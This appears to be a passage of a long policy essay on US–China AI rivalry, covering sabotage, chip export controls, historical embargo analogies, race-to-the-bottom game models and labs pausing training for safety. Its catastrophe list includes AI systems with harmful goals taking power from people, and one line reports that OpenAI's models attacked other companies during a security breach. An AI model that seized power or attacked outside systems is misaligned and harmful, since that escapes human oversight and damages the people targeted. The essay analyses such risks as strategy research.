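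Knowledge is even harder to destroy. Iraq and Syria depended on foreign suppliers for their reactors, and France would not replace Iraq's after the Osirak raid. The United States and China have thousands of researchers who know how to train large models, and most of the basic methods are public. If Braut-Hegghammer's hypothesis about advanced states is right, both countries would rebuild quickly and with more determination. The main exception is China's dependence on foreign chips and chipmaking tools.

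Saboteurs might be able to hide their work among ordinary failures. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training its Llama 3 model in 2024, or about one every three hours, mostly because of faulty hardware, so a few more might go unnoticed. Concealment lowers the risk of retaliation, but a government won't take sabotage as a warning to stop if it doesn't notice it. Ordinary failures can also look like sabotage. After Stuxnet became public, Iran had reason to suspect an enemy whenever a machine broke, and a developer whose largest training run kept failing during a crisis might wrongly blame a foreign government.

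### Delay, and rivals of equal strength

Physical attacks on nuclear programmes have usually gained months, and occasionally years. Where a programme ended for good, something besides the attack helped to end it. Germany lost the Second World War, Iraq was defeated and had to accept inspectors, and Syria fell into civil war. Nothing similar has ended Iran's programme so far, and its enemies went back to war within nine months. An attack on an AI project would therefore probably gain time for something else, such as catching up or negotiating. Bombing has also made negotiation harder, as Iran's treatment of inspectors shows, so a government that sabotages a project to gain time for a treaty may make that treaty less likely.

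The cases are much weaker evidence of what would happen between the United States and China. Almost every target was weaker than its attacker and had no nuclear weapons. Iraq did fire missiles towards Israel's Dimona reactor in 1991, when Israel was nuclear-armed, but they missed by a wide margin. Fuhrmann gives only two examples in which one nuclear power considered striking another's nuclear programme: American talk of attacking the Soviet Union in the 1950s and the Soviet plans against China in 1969. Neither led to an attack. Even if both were fair and independent tests, two cases without an attack would be statistically compatible with any attack rate up to about 78 per cent. No case shows how a nuclear power would respond after losing a project it considered vital.

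## Whether restricting chips and technology calms or sharpens rivalry

Since October 2022 the United States has tried to slow Chinese AI by withholding the chips that train and run it. Researchers can therefore judge containment on four years of evidence from AI itself, rather than by analogy with nuclear technology. They have two separate questions to answer: how much computing power the controls have denied China, and how much worse the controls have made its models.

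### Why chips are the bottleneck

Training a frontier model takes many specialised chips working together. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* says GPT-4 took about 25,000 and cites forecasts that the number could reach millions by 2030. Chips don't spread as methods do when researchers publish or change jobs, because very few companies can carry out each stage of making them. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells the machines that print the finest circuits. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory to feed data to the processor, and almost all of it comes from two South Korean companies and one American one. Hendrycks and colleagues compare the chips to uranium, which allowed the states that secured it to limit the spread of nuclear weapons.

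China trails the United States by less in data-centre power capacity than in AI computing power. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, count over 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in China and 56 in the United States, an American lead of a little over two to one. Estimates of the American lead in AI computing power range from seven to one to nine to one.

### Four years of controls

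In October 2022, the United States banned the sale to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines for making them. Nvidia responded with slower versions that fell just within the limits, and a year later the United States banned those too. According to American Action Forum, a Washington policy institute, the Netherlands and Japan then restricted chipmaking machines, and the United States extended its controls to cloud computing and, in 2026, limited foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models.

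The Trump administration has both tightened and loosened controls on chip exports to China. In April 2025 it stopped sales to China of the H20, which Nvidia had weakened to comply with export rules, and three months later it allowed them again (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). In December 2025 the president announced that Nvidia could sell China the much stronger H200, with the government taking a quarter share. Huamani and Rugaber (2026), in *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports*, report that by 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties. Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell more than 3.4 million.

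Few of these chips reached China. A Commerce official told Congress in July that exports had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Li's *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (2026) notes that both Beijing and Washington were scrutinising the purchases. By November Nvidia had stopped shipping H200s to China.

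Meanwhile, Chinese companies got chips in other ways. American investigators suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers, of diverting restricted Nvidia chips to China. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, now accepts that smugglers are moving computers containing its chips, according to PBS News' account of a Senate hearing on 3 December. City Journal reports that the hardware in a single smuggling case is typically worth more than the annual enforcement budget of the bureau that enforces the restrictions.

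Renting chips abroad was largely legal until 19 November 2026, when a new US rule took effect. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centres using advanced American chips now need a licence to provide significant computing power to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China. The rule also requires licences for most chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which it treats as likely routes for diversion. Tang's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) adds that overseas data centres serving Chinese companies must identify their end users.

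### The effect on computing power

Huawei makes China's leading AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that it will produce 1.5 million of them in 2026, while Nvidia produces 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also much faster. In computing power, Huawei's output is equivalent to about 880,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip from 2022, which is less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's 23 million or so. The Institute for Progress puts Huawei at only 1 to 2 per cent of American output, according to figures David Feith cited in testimony published by the Hudson Institute.

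Huawei has also relied on foreign parts. Its best chip of 2025 contained processors from TSMC and memory from South Korea, and Epoch AI expects Huawei's stockpile to run out in 2026. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese memory alone, its output could stay around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if it smuggled in ten times as much memory as its entire domestic supply in 2028, its output would reach only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

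Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest in China, but it has only an estimated 7 per cent of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite images of Horinger's cooling equipment to estimate how much power its computers could draw, and sales records to estimate which chips they contained. They put its capacity at the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, with a range of 36,000 to 141,000. Even the top figure is only about an eighth of Colossus 2. According to Epoch AI, the world's largest site had the equivalent of 80,000 H100s in August 2024, two years before Horinger did.

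Rented computing makes China's position look better. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) ("China gets round US sanctions through the cloud"), a Russian summary of a *South China Morning Post* report, put the foreign cloud capacity available to China in 2026 at about a million H100 equivalents, more than Huawei will make all year, and forecast 2.8 million by the end of 2027. That forecast came three weeks before the new rule, which could limit Chinese computing more than another ban on shipments would.

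China's chip industry was already behind in 2022, so the controls account for only part of the gap. They stopped Chinese companies from making up for that weakness by buying foreign chips. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so the chips Washington had approved by May 2026 would have roughly equalled Huawei's output for the year. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce by itself until 2028 or 2029. Containment has therefore worked on computing power, and the largest leaks came from exceptions that Washington allowed.

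### The effect on models

China trails the United States by much less in AI models than in chips. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, says the United States has about seven times China's computing capacity but leads by only six to nine months in models. A Mozilla report, described in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, puts the lag at four months for Chinese models that anyone can download.

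Gaps in test scores are a poor way to track the effect of the controls. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence found Chinese models 6 per cent behind in June 2026, after an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, put the gap at about 3 per cent. On the harder Artificial Analysis tests introduced that month, the best Chinese model scores 28 per cent below the best American one. Lags measured in time are more comparable, and they have stayed between roughly four and nine months.

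The size of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If training resources grow at that pace everywhere, China's ninefold deficit in total computing power should put its developers about 22 months behind. But the national total exaggerates their handicap, because American companies divide their chips among more projects and customers. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that a leading American developer has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart, which corresponds to a lag of about 13 months. On this rough calculation, Chinese developers have made up something like four to nine months by other means.

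One of those means is efficiency. 祁 credits Chinese companies with better algorithms, model designs and training methods, which let them approach American performance with far fewer chips. Another is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers and skips much of the expensive trial and error behind them. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that Chinese laboratories have kept up only through talent, loopholes in the chip rules and large-scale distillation. Anthropic sells the models being copied, so it has an interest in stopping distillation. Reuters reported in November 2026 that an American official called distillation the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. No public measurement establishes which account is right.

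Distillation limits what chip controls can achieve, but it also keeps the follower behind, because the follower can copy only what the leader has released. American companies are now trying to prevent distillation. If they succeed just as the cloud rule takes effect, China will lose two of its main ways of compensating for chip controls at once, and the gap between American and Chinese models could start to resemble the gap in chips.

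Chinese chips have so far been more useful for running models than for training them. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, reported that using Huawei's chips had delayed training of DeepSeek's next model, and that DeepSeek still served most of its users with Western hardware. In December 2026, according to TechNode, DeepSeek said that Huawei's Ascend 950 was handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* finds that Chinese chips are beginning to power training runs too.

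### Why controls might calm the rivalry

Withholding chips works more slowly than sabotage, which eases the commitment problem by leaving time to bargain. The chip controls have taken four years to produce their present effect. China has responded with subsidies, smuggling and trade restrictions of its own, but it has not threatened war over the controls.

Controls are also reversible. Washington restored H20 sales in three months, whereas Amazon expects to spend most of a year or longer on its damaged data centres in Bahrain. A government can therefore offer to relax controls in exchange for concessions such as inspections. Because a licence refusal is public, nobody has to guess who was responsible or whether it was an accident.

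A leader that is well ahead may feel less need to hurry, and could use some of its lead to work on safety. Parrack argues that the United States can slow its frontier research without losing its real advantage, which lies in chips rather than in a few months of research. Anthropic similarly warns that a close race would discourage caution on both sides. In these arguments, containment makes the race more stable by making it less close.

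But the follower may not feel calmer, because it sees a rival that is ahead, wants to stay ahead and is making it harder to catch up. Parrack also concedes that theft or distillation could erase the American lead overnight. A leader that had slowed down would then have good reason to speed up again.

### Whose dominance the controls prevent

Supporters often present the controls as a way to stop an authoritarian state from dominating AI. But the controls are also a means of securing American dominance, and some supporters openly want the widest possible gap. American Compass, a conservative think tank, says the controls aim for "as large of a lead as possible" in total computing power. Anthropic hopes to "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months. If capability doubled every six months, the leader would be about 2.2 times as capable as the follower with a seven-month lead, 4 times with a 12-month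 lead and 16 times with a 24-month lead.

That need not amount to dominance, because nuclear deterrence, slow production and the rival's countermeasures limit any lead, but it does move in that direction. The accounting rule can show the effect if it is applied to each country separately. Suppose, with invented numbers, that controls cut the chance of Chinese dominance from 5 to 2 per cent and raise the chance of American dominance from 15 to 25 per cent. The total chance of dominance then rises by seven percentage points. Suppose also that the risk of catastrophe without a dominant power is 20 per cent.

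| Risk under Chinese dominance | Risk under American dominance | Change in total risk, before W |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30% | −0.2 points |
| 60% | 40% | +0.8 points |
| 40% | 40% | +1.4 points |
| 80% | 25% | −1.3 points |

Only someone who thinks Chinese dominance would be much more dangerous than American dominance should expect the American restrictions to reduce risk. Many people have reasons to think so, but they are arguing for an American victory. Someone worried about dominance by anyone should want controls that end once the United States has a comfortable lead, and none of the American rules contains such a limit.

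Chan (2026) told a House committee that Chinese policymakers are not pursuing AGI. If that is right, the controls prevent a bid for dominance that was unlikely anyway, but their effect on the American lead is just as large.

Other chip restrictions would entrench the leader less. Hendrycks and colleagues would track chips mainly to keep them from terrorists and small pariah states, a goal that Washington and Beijing share. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (2026) argues that the rules should protect America's lead in total computing power instead of keeping China's chips a generation behind. Such rules would still aim to keep America ahead, but they could hold its lead at two to one as easily as at ten to one.

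### Self-sufficiency and retaliation

Critics say that controls push China to build its own chip industry, which would end American leverage. Huawei is expected to make 1.5 million chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. But Anthropic points out that Beijing's big chip programmes began years before the controls, so some of this effort would have happened anyway. China is also not close to succeeding. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030. The controls have probably made Chinese companies more willing to buy inferior domestic chips, which gives Huawei more customers and experience. Any loss of American leverage would come in the 2030s, when a threat to withhold chips might no longer worry anyone.

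Retaliation has come much faster. In December 2024, a day after Washington restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory to China, Beijing banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. China refines most of the world's rare earths, metals that go into the magnets of motors, missiles and chipmaking machines. In April 2025, during a fight over tariffs, it began to require licences to export seven of them. That October, shortly after Washington extended its export blacklist to the subsidiaries of listed companies, Beijing announced controls on foreign goods containing even small amounts of Chinese rare earths. In November the two governments suspended their latest measures for a year.

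China's retaliation worked, at least in part. SemiAnalysis reports that the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the United States had to resume sales of Nvidia chips to get China to restart shipments of crucial materials. The episode had mixed effects on stability. Each government found that it could hurt the other without using force, and they reached a bargain. But each also learned that depending on the other is dangerous, and both have since spent heavily to reduce that dependence. Once they are less dependent, they will have less to lose from a complete break.

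### What Taiwan is worth

The controls also affect what China would lose in a war over Taiwan, which Beijing claims and Washington helps to arm. Until 2020 Huawei was among the largest customers of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, and a war that wrecked the island's factories would have crippled Chinese technology companies along with American ones. The more completely Washington cuts China off from those factories, the less China would lose if they stopped working.

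China might gain relative to the United States if a blockade or war disrupted chip production. Suppose it removed 90 per cent of Nvidia's output and left Huawei's untouched. Nvidia's annual output would fall from about 26 times Huawei's to 2.6 times. A government that believed AI would soon decide the balance of power would then have a reason to attack that it did not have when both countries relied on the same factories.

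Several things weaken this incentive. Chips already in American data centres would keep running, so America's overall advantage would shrink slowly. A war over Taiwan would harm China far more than a chip shortage does, because it would cut off most of China's seaborne trade and perhaps lead to a nuclear exchange. China's leaders also want Taiwan for reasons that long predate AI, so chips alone are unlikely to decide whether they attack, though the controls still add to the risk of war.

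Hendrycks and colleagues want the United States to make advanced chips at home so that a crisis over Taiwan could not cut off its supply. China would then gain less from destroying Taiwan's chip factories. But the United States would also have less reason to defend Taiwan, and China might come to doubt that it would.

### Oil in 1941 and technology in the Cold War

The case most often cited against economic containment is the oil embargo on Japan. In July 1941, after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, President Roosevelt froze Japan's assets in the United States. The officials who ran the freeze released no money for oil, and within weeks it had become a complete oil embargo. Some historians think this went further than Roosevelt intended. Britain and the Dutch government in exile joined the embargo. Japan had bought roughly four-fifths of its oil from the United States and had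 enough in storage for perhaps two years, or less if it fought. In December it attacked Pearl Harbor and set out to seize the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies.

Dale Copeland, whose work on declining powers bears on preventive war, built a theory of trade around cases like this. In *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015) he argued that dependence on trade encourages peace when leaders expect the trade to continue, and war when they expect to lose it. Let q be the chance that trade continues, B its benefit and C the harm from being cut off. The expected value of staying at peace is then

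q × B − (1 − q) × C.

Suppose a heavily dependent state gains B = 10 if trade continues and loses C = 30 if it is cut off. If it is 90 per cent sure that trade will continue, peace is worth 6. If it is 90 per cent sure of being cut off, peace is worth −26, and it would prefer a war worth −15. A state that trades little, with B = 2 and C = 3, values peace at −2.5 when it is 90 per cent sure of being cut off, so it has no such reason to fight.

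The embargo was only one cause of the war. Japan had been fighting in China since 1937, while it could still buy American oil, and Washington imposed the embargo in response to Japan's expansion. The embargo left Japan's leaders to choose between giving up most of what they had conquered and fighting before the oil ran out.

Western controls on the Soviet bloc lasted much longer and led to no war. From 1950 to 1994 the United States and its allies coordinated them through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM), which restricted weapons and many civilian technologies with military uses, including advanced computers. The Soviet Union copied IBM's machines and bought restricted technology through front companies, but it stayed years behind in computing. In one serious leak in the 1980s, a Toshiba subsidiary sold the Soviet Union machine tools for making quieter submarine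 propellers.

| | Japan, 1941 | Soviet bloc | China, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the controls withheld | Most of its oil | Advanced technology | The best AI chips |
| Would its stocks run out? | Within about two years | No | No, but they fall behind |
| Could it seize a replacement? | Yes, in the Dutch East Indies | No | Probably not |
| Other trade with the West | Almost none after the freeze | Some, more from the 1970s | Very large |
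| Could its rival retaliate with nuclear weapons? | No | Yes | Yes |

Japan's navy could not sail without oil, but the Soviet Union could run its economy and army without Western computers. Soviet leaders also faced no deadline, could not have solved the problem by conquest, and would have risked nuclear war with a major attack on the West. Any of these differences might explain the peace, and we cannot tell from two cases which mattered most. Copeland himself partly credits trade for the improvement in relations during the early 1970s and late 1980s, when Soviet leaders hoped for more of it.

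China's position is much closer to the Soviet Union's. It has nuclear weapons and a vast trade in other goods, and it can keep using the chips it already has. Seizing Taiwan's chip factories would gain China little, because they could not run for long without foreign machines, parts and chemicals.

Chip restrictions resemble the 1941 oil embargo on Japan in that the target's position weakens over time. Chips aren't used up as oil is, but they lose value relative to a rival's. If the largest American data centres keep doubling in capacity every seven months, a Chinese stock of chips that doesn't grow will lose about nine-tenths of its relative strength in two years, roughly the time Japan had before its oil would run out. This would matter little to leaders who see AI as one industry among many, but leaders who thought computing power would soon decide who dominates might feel the same urgency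 as Japan's leaders did.

According to Copeland's theory, controls are safest when they are narrow and the target both expects its other trade to continue and knows what it could do to have them relaxed. The Cold War controls came closer to this than the 1941 freeze did. American chip policy is narrow enough, but it has tightened, loosened and tightened again in under two years, partly for reasons unrelated to China's actions. So Beijing has little reason to expect that restraint would restore its access to the chips.

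## Accidents, misuse and tyranny under one leader and under several

Preventing dominance also changes the risk of catastrophes that don't involve war between states. A hurried developer could lose control of its AI, terrorists could use AI to build a weapon, or a small group could use AI to seize power permanently. Competition among several leading developers tends to raise the risk of accidents and misuse, while a single leader raises the risk of a worldwide tyranny. These dangers make up much of H and M, the accounting rule's terms for the risk with a dominant power and the risk without one.

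### How a race causes accidents

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled teams racing to build the first powerful AI, each of which can go faster by taking fewer precautions. The model has five variables:

- **Number of teams (n).**
- **Capability (c).** Each team's skill is a random number between 0 and μ. If μ is large, skill decides the race and cutting corners gains little.
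- **Safety (s).** Each team chooses a level from 0, for no precautions, to 1, for complete safety. The team with the highest c − s wins.
- **Enmity (e).** A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe success at 1 − e. With an enmity of 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.
- **Information.** Teams may know nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's.

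The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

Take two teams that know nobody's capability, so each has an even chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount z, its chance of winning rises by z/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to the team, so it gains z × s × e / μ. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases it has added z to the risk of disaster, so it loses z/2. The gain and the loss are equal when

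s = μ / (2e),

up to the maximum of 1. With an enmity of 1 and μ = 1, both teams choose a safety level of 0.5, and the race ends in disaster half the time. With μ = 2, skill matters so much that neither team cuts corners at all. For n teams, n replaces the 2 in the formula, so five teams with μ = 2 choose a safety level of only 0.4.

If every team's capability is public, the best team always wins, and its safety level is its lead over the second team divided by the enmity. With an enmity of 1, a lead of 0.6 means a 40 per cent risk of disaster and a lead of 0.2 means an 80 per cent risk. The table shows the overall risk of disaster in several cases, calculated from the model's formulas.

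| Teams | Enmity | μ | Teams know nobody's capability | Only their own | Everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 3% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 1% | 22% |

More teams usually mean more danger, except when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, as in the last two rows. In that case only weak teams take risks, and with five teams the winner is rarely weak.

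More information also tends to raise the risk. A team that learns it is weak has reason to gamble, and a leader that learns its rival is close has reason to hurry. This counts only partly against the greater transparency that Kreps and the supporters of MAIM favour. Real developers already know a good deal about one another from public tests, so the realistic comparison is between the last two columns, where disclosure sometimes helps. Armstrong and colleagues also leave out inspections of how careful a rival is being, which could help both sides keep an agreement.

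*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* suggests that the effect of transparency depends on timing. Early in a race, a leader can learn from reliable monitoring that its rival is far behind, so it can be more careful. Near the end, the follower may learn that it is about to lose, and may then deploy an unsafe system in desperation.

The model of Armstrong and colleagues covers only the risk from haste. In the model, a team with no rivals has no reason to cut corners and so never has an accident, but a real monopolist could still have one by misunderstanding its own system. The model also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster, though a careless developer in third place might cause one too.

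### Whether fear of disaster stops a race

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, asked when two countries would hold back. In their model for RAND, each country develops AGI either at a normal pace or at an accelerated pace that neglects safety. The country that gets AGI first receives A and the other receives B. If either accelerates, both suffer a cost c, which stands for loss of control, misuse and war. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival accelerates has a chance x, below one half, of coming first anyway. Accelerating against a cautious rival therefore raises a country's expected reward by

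(0.5 − x) × (A − B).

With A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.2, this gain is 24. If c is 10, each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because both end up with 50 when they could have had 60 each by holding back. If c is 40, a country does better by holding back as long as its rival does. But mutual racing is also stable, because a country that slowed down alone would still suffer the 40 and would usually come second.

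Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, think the AI race is a trust dilemma, which is less hopeless than a prisoner's dilemma because states prefer mutual restraint and race only if they expect others to race. The LessWrong essay *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* also rejects the more pessimistic reading.

Abraham and colleagues then let the countries choose repeatedly until AGI arrives, earning something from AI in the meantime. With c = 10 and a 10 per cent chance that AGI arrives in each round, restraint is stable if it earns at least 1.6 more per round than accelerating does. If the chance is 50 per cent, restraint must earn at least 14 more per round. Restraint therefore gets harder to sustain as AGI comes closer. It is harder still if the faster developer also earns more in the meantime, as AI companies usually expect to.

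*Strategic Preemption* reaches a bleaker result. Suppose that deploying AGI costs 10, that it has an even chance of being safe, and that a disaster would cost each side 100. A prize of 60 is then a bad gamble, because the side that deploys first can expect

0.5 × 60 − 0.5 × 100 − 10 = −30.

But a side that waits while its rival deploys can expect −50, since it faces the same risk of disaster and gets no prize. Both sides therefore rush to deploy. The expected cost of disaster, 50, is the same either way, so it doesn't affect the choice. Even if the disaster were ten times worse, going first would still be better by 20. In this example, any prize between 20 and 120 leads both sides to deploy even though both expect to lose, and the paper calls this range the "suicide region".

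Abraham and colleagues find that greater danger encourages restraint, while *Strategic Preemption* finds that it makes no difference. The findings differ because a country in the first model, from RAND, can help avert the disaster by holding back, whereas the second model assumes that the rival will deploy anyway. Which model applies depends on whether a government still believes it can persuade its rival to wait.

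Greater danger can speed up a race if each side trusts itself more than its rival to build AI safely. Suppose a disaster would cause 100 units of harm, and a developer puts its own chance of building safe AI at 60 per cent and its rival's at 40 per cent. The developer then expects to avoid 0.2 × 100 = 20 units of harm by going first, and this gain grows with the size of the disaster. *Strategic Preemption* cites the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI as people who justify competing in this way.

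Root also lets the two countries sabotage each other. In a single round, cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but in equilibrium each country sabotages the other. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated rounds or the chance of a preemptive strike makes the rivalry worse. Repeated rounds usually help rivals cooperate because each can punish the other's cheating later, but that threat does little to deter a side that expects to win for good before the punishment comes.

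None of these models is based on data about real races, and each treats a country as one rational player, but they suggest that how a government prevents dominance matters. If the second side could keep 40 per cent of the prize in the suicide-region example, the smallest prize worth rushing for would rise from 20 to 100. Making dominance impossible, for instance by keeping nuclear deterrents secure, would similarly weaken the incentive to rush because coming second would be more tolerable. Bringing two developers level while both still expect the winner to take everything would strengthen that incentive.

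### Whether a leader would spend its lead on safety

A developer far ahead of its rivals can stop to test its systems and still finish first. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this part of the case for racing in *The Free World Must Prevail*. He argued that the United States could use part of a healthy lead to work on safety during the most dangerous stage of AI development. A country with a two-year lead could stop for six months and stay ahead, which would be impossible with a lead of two months.

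Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum oppose racing but report another argument for this plan. Safety researchers may learn most from the most capable systems, which could also do some of the research. If so, a leader that paused after building a powerful model would learn more than a world that had paused earlier.

Katzke and Futerman accept the racers' assumptions and argue that these count against racing. AI would give its first builder a decisive military advantage only if its capabilities grew extremely fast, and that is when the builder would be most likely to lose control of it. Rivals would also have reason to attack a country that was about to gain such an advantage. The two argue that rivals would hold back only if they did not understand what was at stake, did not know about the project, or thought they could still win. But rivals would think they could win only if the race were close,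 which would leave the leader little time for safety.

Even a country that finished first in the AI race would have had to avoid a war, keep control of its AI and stop the people in charge of that AI from destroying democracy at home. If it had an 80 per cent chance of managing each, its chance of managing all three would be only about 50 per cent.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five catastrophes that AI could cause:

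- AI systems with harmful goals take power from people.
- Someone uses obedient AI to dominate the world.
- A state starts a war to stop a rival from getting AGI.
- Rapid changes weaken society until it breaks down.
- People hand over more and more decisions to AI until they no longer have control.

They point out that these five scenarios rest on different assumptions, so rejecting one gives little reason to reject the others. If each had an independent 5 per cent chance of happening, the chance of at least one would be about 23 per cent. Extra months of technical safety research would help prevent the first much more than the rest.

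A country that uses up some of its lead to make AI safer lowers the risk of losing control of AI but raises the risk of being overtaken, which Rendall and colleagues stress. Its safety work also might not prevent accidents in the country that is behind. They note that a weaker state losing ground might let AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, and the AI could misread a crisis or be deceived by an adversary.

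Anthropic has since given up some of its lead. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, announced that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first main stage of training, by at least six weeks. It did so to make the model harder to steal and better aligned, meaning more reliable at doing what its developers intend. No accident forced the decision. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei explaining that the delay is substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. For a company with a three-month lead, a six-week delay would use up about half of it.

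OpenAI has also paused training for a time. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said a security breach in which its models attacked other companies had forced the pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that such pauses were a good first step but companies needed predictable, verifiable limits on their pace.

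Anthropic's delay shows that a leader will sometimes give up part of its lead for safety, but the likely effect is small. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research, and its competitors did not have to wait.

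Anthropic also promised to wait at least 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on improving AI. The mathematician Olle Häggström supposed that AI might go through six more generations once it began to improve itself, which would make the waits total 12 weeks. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compared the promise to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

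Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested waiting periods in the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. A 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The delays are short because researchers can keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Both delays are much shorter than the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped for in September, when *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for progress slow enough for risk prevention to keep up.

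Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. On that view, even a leader that used its whole advantage to work on safety would not have enough time. Amodei is more optimistic about what developers can achieve by making good choices. He rejects a full pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

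### When sabotage removes the slack, and when it buys time

Sabotage that slows the leader leaves it less time for safety. A company that had planned six weeks of security work might decide, after losing a data centre, that it no longer had time for it. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, with public information and an enmity of 1, cutting a lead from 0.6 to 0.2 doubles the risk of disaster from 40 to 80 per cent. Sabotage would probably also make the two sides more hostile. In the same model, with a lead of 0.4, a rise in enmity from 0.5 to 1 lowers the winner's safety level from 0.8 to 0.4.

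But sabotage also delays dangerous AI, which could give safety researchers everywhere more time. If it hits only the leader, the time gained cannot exceed the leader's lead. For example, if the leader is seven months ahead and sabotage sets it back a year, the follower builds it first, seven months after the leader would have. If both sides lose a year, the world gains a full year and the leader keeps its lead. Damage to something both depend on, such as the supply of advanced chips, might have this effect, as might sabotage by each side against the other.

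The extra time helps only if safety research continues during it. *Strategic Preemption* assumes that after t years of safety research, the chance that AGI will be safe is

1 − e^(−λt),

where e is the mathematical constant 2.718 and λ is the rate at which researchers learn. With an invented λ of 0.2, three years of research give a 45 per cent chance of safe AGI.

| Extra time for safety research | Chance that AGI is safe |
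|---|---|
| None | 45% |
| Six weeks | 46% |
| One year | 55% |
| Two years | 63% |

A year's delay for everyone would therefore be worth ten percentage points. If the developers cancelled a year of safety work to catch up, the delay would be worth nothing. Sabotage is most likely to gain useful time when it comes early, slows all the leading projects, and leaves intact the developers' safety teams and contacts with one another. The record of attacks on nuclear programmes suggests that it would be hard to meet all these conditions.

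Slowing the follower would lengthen the leader's lead. Lifland recommends an immediate pause and then an agreement with China. If no agreement is possible, he recommends that the United States develop AI as slowly as it can without losing, while slowing China to buy more time. This would give American developers more time to be careful, but it would also bring the United States closer to dominance, and nobody could force it to spend the extra time on safety.

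### Misuse with one actor and with five

The number of actors matters for misuse because each one is another possible source of catastrophe. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the spread of AI skilled in hacking and virology would make it easier for terrorists and other rogue actors to cause mass harm. If each actor with dangerous AI has an independent 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe each year, the risk over ten years with N actors is

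1 − 0.99^(10N).

The ten-year risk of catastrophe is 9.6 per cent with one actor and 39.5 per cent with five. However, the actors' failures may not be independent, because one way of defeating safeguards might work against several developers' models. If half of each actor's risk came from a cause shared by all five, the ten-year risk with five actors would fall to 26 per cent, because some of the five possible catastrophes would be the same event.

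The actors might also protect one another. One country's AI could find the flaws that another country's criminals planned to exploit, or detect a new disease early enough to contain it. If each of the other four actors has an independent 30 per cent chance of stopping a catastrophe, the chance that all four fail is 0.7^4, or about 24 per cent.

| Actors and assumptions | Risk over ten years |
|---|---|
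| One actor | 9.6% |
| Five, independent | 39.5% |
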